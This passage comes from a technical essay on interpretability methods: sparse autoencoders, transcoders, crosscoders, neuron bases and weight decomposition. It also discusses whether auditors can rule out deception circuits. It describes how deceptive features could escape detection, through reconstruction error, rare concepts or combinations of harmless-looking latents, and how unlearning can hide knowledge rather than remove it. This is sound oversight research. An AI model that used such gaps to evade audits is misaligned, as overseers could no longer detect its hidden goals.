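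Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two latents are active together reduced the problem and made the remaining connections easier to interpret. But this correction underestimates inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it. A large weight is therefore only a candidate to test by intervention, and a small corrected weight doesn't show that one latent has no influence on the other.

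### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also seem to do nothing because later layers compensate for it, which is called self-repair. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. When we ablate it, a later head that normally adds nothing adds 1.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2 instead of 2.

Kamath and colleagues found signs of this when they edited the "Aunt Sally" circuit. They suspected that when one head stopped attending to a token, another head in a later layer started attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the unedited heads, they could produce the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads. They report this only in a footnote and haven't studied it in detail, but it fits the explanation well.

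Kramár and colleagues measured a related form of cancellation, between a component's direct effect on the output through the residual stream and its indirect effect through the layers in between. For one component that attribution had badly underestimated, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effect must have cancelled nearly all of it.

Gradient estimates can be far off when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that causes the cancellation reveals the component's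 large direct effect.

Normalisation can produce some compensation by itself. In the example with the activation (6, 8), suppose both coordinates support the correct answer equally. Their combined reading is 1.4 before the ablation. Afterwards it would be 0.8 if the normalisation factor were frozen, but it is 1 when the factor adjusts. The drop is a third smaller than with a frozen factor, even though no later head or neuron changes what it does.

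A null result therefore needs a second run, with the later attention patterns, feed-forward outputs and normalisation factors held at their original values. If the ablation still has no effect, the latent probably has little direct influence on the output. If it now has a large effect, the latent mattered but the network could compensate. The first run measures the total effect, which matters for removing a dangerous behaviour because compensation would preserve the behaviour. Explaining the unedited model also requires the direct effect, which the second run measures.

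### How errors compound

Dictionaries that work well separately can fail when inserted together. The first dictionary's reconstruction error changes the input to the next layer. The second dictionary then encodes an activation unlike those it was trained on and adds its own error, and both errors carry forward to later layers.

For a rough illustration, suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of 1% and enlarges the error it receives by 10%. Without the enlargement, the errors would add up to at most 17%. With it, they reach

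1% × (1.1¹⁷ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 41%

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active latents per token. But the replacement model built from it matched the original model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. They had trained the transcoder on activations from the original model, not on the altered inputs it received in the replacement model.

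Adding the errors back, as in the local replacement model, restores the original run but doesn't solve the problem for interventions, because the stored errors were computed on the unedited prompt and the correct errors would be different after an edit.

Kamath and colleagues studied attention using SAEs on the whole residual stream at every layer. They chose this over combining dictionaries for attention outputs with transcoders for feed-forward layers, because with that combination errors accumulated in the stream and came to dominate the graphs. Each SAE reconstructs the stream afresh, which reduced the errors, but the connections through feed-forward layers were no longer linear and might be specific to one prompt.

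### Dictionaries that span several layers

A crosscoder is a dictionary shared by several layers. Its latents read from all of these layers, and each latent has a separate direction for reconstructing each layer. A feature that lasts for ten layers can then be one latent instead of ten. However, the value of a latent that reads from both early and late layers can depend on later parts of the computation, so the latent can't serve directly as an early step in a causal explanation.

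Cross-layer transcoders avoid this by reading from one layer and writing only to that layer and later ones. Ameisen and colleagues compared theirs with separate transcoders for each layer, using 10 million latents in both cases. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the separate ones.

Two measures capture how much of the graph for another prompt runs through latents instead of reconstruction errors. On the first, which gives credit for partial explanations, the cross-layer version scored 0.80 and the separate transcoders 0.78. On the second, which rewards complete paths from input to output, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 and the separate transcoders 0.37.

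Path length can account for most of this difference. If latents explain 80% of the influence at each step, a path of 2.3 steps retains 0.80^2.3, or 0.60. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps retains 0.40. These figures are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, but the path lengths come from a different prompt, so the agreement may be partly luck. The cross-layer version's advantage on complete paths may therefore come mainly from having fewer steps rather than from explaining each step better, and having fewer steps can make a graph unfaithful.

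The cross-layer version also had no clear lead in tests of how well the local replacement model responded to edits. The directions of the responses were about equally accurate for both kinds of transcoder. The separate transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the edit, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers.

Editing a cross-layer latent can apply its effect twice. Suppose the latent writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and in the original model the first unit causes the second. Adding both during a normal run produces 2 units at layer 3, one from the edit and one from the model's own response. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate all the edited feed-forward outputs in advance and hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers. This also suppresses genuine responses within the range, so the measured effect depends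 on where the range ends.

### Training on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE addresses the errors differently. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the loss measures how much the predictions change:

L = KL(p, q) + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

where p and q are the model's predictions with the original activation and with the reconstruction. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

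Suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate of an activation, and two reconstructions have errors of (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Ordinary SAE training gives the second a lower loss, because its squared error is 0.25 instead of 1. End-to-end training gives the first a lower loss, because it leaves the output unchanged. If several dictionaries are trained together in this way, the later ones can also learn to compensate for the errors of the earlier ones.

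This brings the dictionary closer to what affects the network's predictions, but the model's output is no longer independent evidence about the latents. A low KL divergence mainly confirms that training worked, so interventions not used in training become more important.

The reconstruction could also produce the right output through unusual computation in the later layers. Penalising changes in the later activations discourages this, but the penalty still covers only unedited inputs. The loss also doesn't reward keeping information that the model represents but rarely uses. A feature that affects the predictions on one token in a million could disappear from the dictionary while barely increasing the loss, even if it matters a great deal on that token.

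## Whether the basis is complete

A dictionary can be complete in three senses. Its latents may reproduce the whole activation, cover every concept the network represents, or account for every step of the computation. These senses don't imply one another. The coordinates of an activation reproduce it perfectly but need not match any concepts, and a list of every concept would not show how the network combines them.

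One good latent is enough to show that a model represents a concept, but showing that no feature in a circuit serves to deceive the user is much harder, because that claim covers everything in the circuit. Even if auditors read the description of every latent and find nothing about deception, a signal for deception could be in the reconstruction error or belong to a concept too rare to have a latent. Deception could also arise from a combination of harmless-looking latents for what is true, what the user believes and what the user wants to hear. The claim therefore requires the basis to be complete in all three respects.

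Testing the model's behaviour can't make up for an incomplete basis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to lose hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### What the reconstruction error contains

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) fits a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. The map predicts about half of the error vector, and a similar map predicts more than 90% of the variation in the error's size.

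Testing whether a linear map can predict the reconstruction error from the activation can help identify the error's source. Suppose an activation is a sum of three features at right angles, and the dictionary has latents for only two. The error is then the activation's component along the third, which a linear map recovers exactly. Shrinkage is also linearly predictable, because if the reconstruction is always 10% too short, the error is a tenth of the activation. But if the encoder activates the wrong latents, the error depends on which thresholds the activation crossed, and a linear map can't reproduce that.

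The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

At a fixed L0, a larger dictionary can remove only part of the reconstruction error. When Engels and colleagues moved to larger SAEs, the predictable part of the error shrank, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and half of that is unpredictable, an enormous dictionary with the same L0 would still leave about 10%. Gao and colleagues had similarly needed a term that doesn't fall with the number of latents to fit their reconstruction errors. Allowing more active latents reduces the remaining error, but at some point the code is no longer sparse.

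Some of the activation may not be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which many researchers had dismissed as training failures. When they removed the subspace these latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE, few dense latents appeared, so the density came from the activations. Some of the latents tracked position in the text, for example, which every token has.

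### Why the error does more damage than random noise

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence.

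A random error is a mild baseline, because most of it falls in directions that barely affect the output. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If the output depended on only 50 of them, about 6.5% of a random error's squared length would fall in those 50. An SAE error of the same length with 26% there would increase KL divergence about four times as much, since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error.

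In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared SAE errors with a fairer baseline, random errors that follow the directions in which real activations vary. Against this baseline, the SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful, so "pathological" was probably too strong a word. Lying in the directions where the network's activations normally vary is enough to make SAE errors do more damage than uniform noise.

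This still counts against completeness, because those directions carry the information the model uses. In the attribution graph for the scrambled malware request, for example, errors hid what led to the refusal. Stacking dictionaries compounds such errors.

### Concepts too rare for a latent

Rare concepts barely affect the training loss, so they are the most likely to lack a latent. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even their dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

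The researchers also compared how often concepts such as chemical elements and foods occurred in text with whether each dictionary had a latent for them. A dictionary had an even chance of having a latent for a concept whose frequency was roughly 1/N, where N is the number of latents that were ever active. By that estimate, a dictionary needs about a billion active latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The researchers thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had taken.

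The size of the SAE alone is a serious obstacle. Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, has a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. An SAE with a billion latents for a stream of that width has about 10 trillion weights (5,120 for each latent's encoder and as many for its decoder), roughly 300 times as many as the model itself.

Later work gives reasons to think that the estimate is too optimistic. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, even a dictionary with one latent for every feature recovered mostly the common ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* adds a theoretical reason. Suppose the r-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to r^−(1+α), and covering its manifold with n latents leaves an error proportional to n^−β. The division of latents that minimises the total error gives concept r a number of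 latents

n(r) ∝ r^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If α is greater than β, the common concepts take up a fixed share of the dictionary, however large the dictionary gets. The number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 5.6 times as many concepts. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs are in this regime.

One remedy is to train on text where the concept is less rare. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained SAEs for one subject area, using a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. These captured more of the area's rare concepts than general SAEs did. The method helps an auditor who already suspects something about, say, bioweapons, but is much less useful for finding a concept that nobody has thought of.

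Examining more text also cannot rule out rare behaviour. If some behaviour never occurs in a billion independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about three in a billion. A model that processes a trillion tokens a day could still show it 3,000 times daily, and an adversary who knows the trigger could produce it at will. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of what is in a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

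### Whether there is one correct list

So far we have assumed that there is a definite list of concepts, some of which the dictionary lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether such a list exists. They used "canonical units" to mean a unique, complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

The first test of completeness was stitching, which moves latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Suppose an activation is f + g, where f and g are perpendicular and have length 1, and the small SAE has a latent only for f. The small SAE's squared error is then 1. Adding the large SAE's latent for g lowers the error to 0. Adding the large SAE's latent for f instead would count f twice and raise the error to 2, so that latent has to replace the small SAE's latent for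 f.

Leask and colleagues found two kinds of latent in the large SAEs. Some lowered the error when added to a smaller SAE and carried information that it had missed. Others could be swapped for similar latents in the smaller SAE, often several at a time. By adding and swapping latents, they could turn a small SAE into a large one step by step.

They also trained a second SAE on the first one's directions, the technique that split the "Einstein" latent into parts. Latents in large SAEs often turned out to be combinations of directions resembling latents in smaller ones. A larger dictionary therefore fills gaps but also replaces simple latents with compounds, so it is not clear that increasing the size ever leads to the right set of features.

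The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, so the parts it found miss nearly half of what distinguishes those latents. The finding also concerns only SAEs, which favour compounds for the reasons discussed above. It shows that current SAEs can't be relied on to find canonical units, but it doesn't prove that networks lack them.

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This works well for exploring data but is awkward for an auditor, because "this dictionary has no latent for deception" may be true at one size and false at another, even though the network is the same.

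### If the neurons are already clean

A feed-forward layer's own neurons are an alternative basis for describing its computation, and they leave no reconstruction error. The case for replacing them with a dictionary rested largely on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, one of the people who helped establish that belief rejected it.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its best-known examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2020 he and colleagues described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames,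 and rounded shapes suppress it.

Cammarata's general explanation is that neurons start detecting additional, related concepts during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the meanings were unrelated. Superposition would make such groupings close to arbitrary, but in Cammarata's account the network groups concepts because they are similar.

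The vision results are his strongest evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and now considers 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that represented arbitrary mixtures.

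That makes it unlikely that the original layer was unreadable because it had too few neurons. It doesn't show that everything a network represents can be found by examining single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same model and found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. These filled gaps in the known set of orientations.

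For language models, the essay gives preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools, a different model (GPT-2 XL) and a different standard. A closer comparison is his current estimate that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

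That estimate depends far more on what counts as "one job" than on random sampling, which adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points. Cammarata himself says that the share depends on how many weak activations are included and how broadly a single thing is defined, and he advises against relying on a precise number. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

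Nanda's other objection would apply even if the audit were exactly right. He worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody understands. There are also about five trillion pairs of poles, and describing each pole doesn't explain what later layers do with a pair.

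Readable neurons wouldn't eliminate superposition from the residual stream. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the stream, and Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million such directions in 5,120 dimensions. These directions form an overcomplete basis, so they overlap. The attention layers that read from the stream also have no neurons to inspect.

### What the companion paper adds

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward neurons. They define a neuron by its role in circuits, tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. In their summary, they are more cautious than the essay, which gave a figure of 90%. They say that a majority of neurons have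 either a single role or one role far more important than the rest, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activation range. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Whether that is small depends on the purpose. Early scaling studies found that loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so a loss 2.9% higher corresponds to a model trained with a little over half the compute. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that the weak activations still contribute to the model's performance.

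The descriptions passed several predictive tests. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison passages were random text, which rarely exposes a description that is too broad. A harder test simulated the neuron's activations token by token from the description and put the simulated values back into the model. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The team also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

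These tests combine prediction with intervention, and few SAE latents have passed tests this demanding. But the tests work best where a neuron is strongly active, so such descriptions would miss a rare, dangerous function that depends on many weak activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

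Together with the finding by Arora and colleagues that neuron circuits can be as sparse and faithful as SAE circuits, this work weakens the case for learning a dictionary just to get readable units. It doesn't provide the completeness an auditor needs. A fact spread over many neurons is easier to study if the neurons are readable, but the auditor still has to find all of them.

### Decomposing the weights

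Another approach divides up the network's weights, which are the same for every input, instead of its activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ u(c) v(c)ᵀ

Part c reads the input along the direction v(c) and writes along u(c). For every input, a small trained network estimates each part's importance, a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between its g and 1, so a part with g = 0 can be present, absent or partly present. The main network's output has to stay the same, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

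Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and each input has only one non-zero coordinate. W can be split into one part for each coordinate. On the input (1, 0), changing the strength of the second part does not affect the output, so only the first part is important. W can also be split into two parts along the diagonals, but both are needed on every input. The penalty therefore favours the parts that match how the network's inputs vary.

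This method includes the ablation test in its training and tests random combinations of parts as well as single ones. It recovered known mechanisms in small networks more accurately than its predecessor from earlier that year, which needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Goodfire published an account of the work in June 2025. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, which Goodfire published in May 2026, turns to language models.

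The parts must add up to the original weights, so the list can't leave anything out the way an SAE can leave out a rare feature. However, training can separate two mechanisms only if some input uses one without the other. A mechanism that no training input triggers would have zero importance throughout training, so the method could divide it among several parts or merge it with others. An auditor would know that some weights had no explained use, but not what those weights do.
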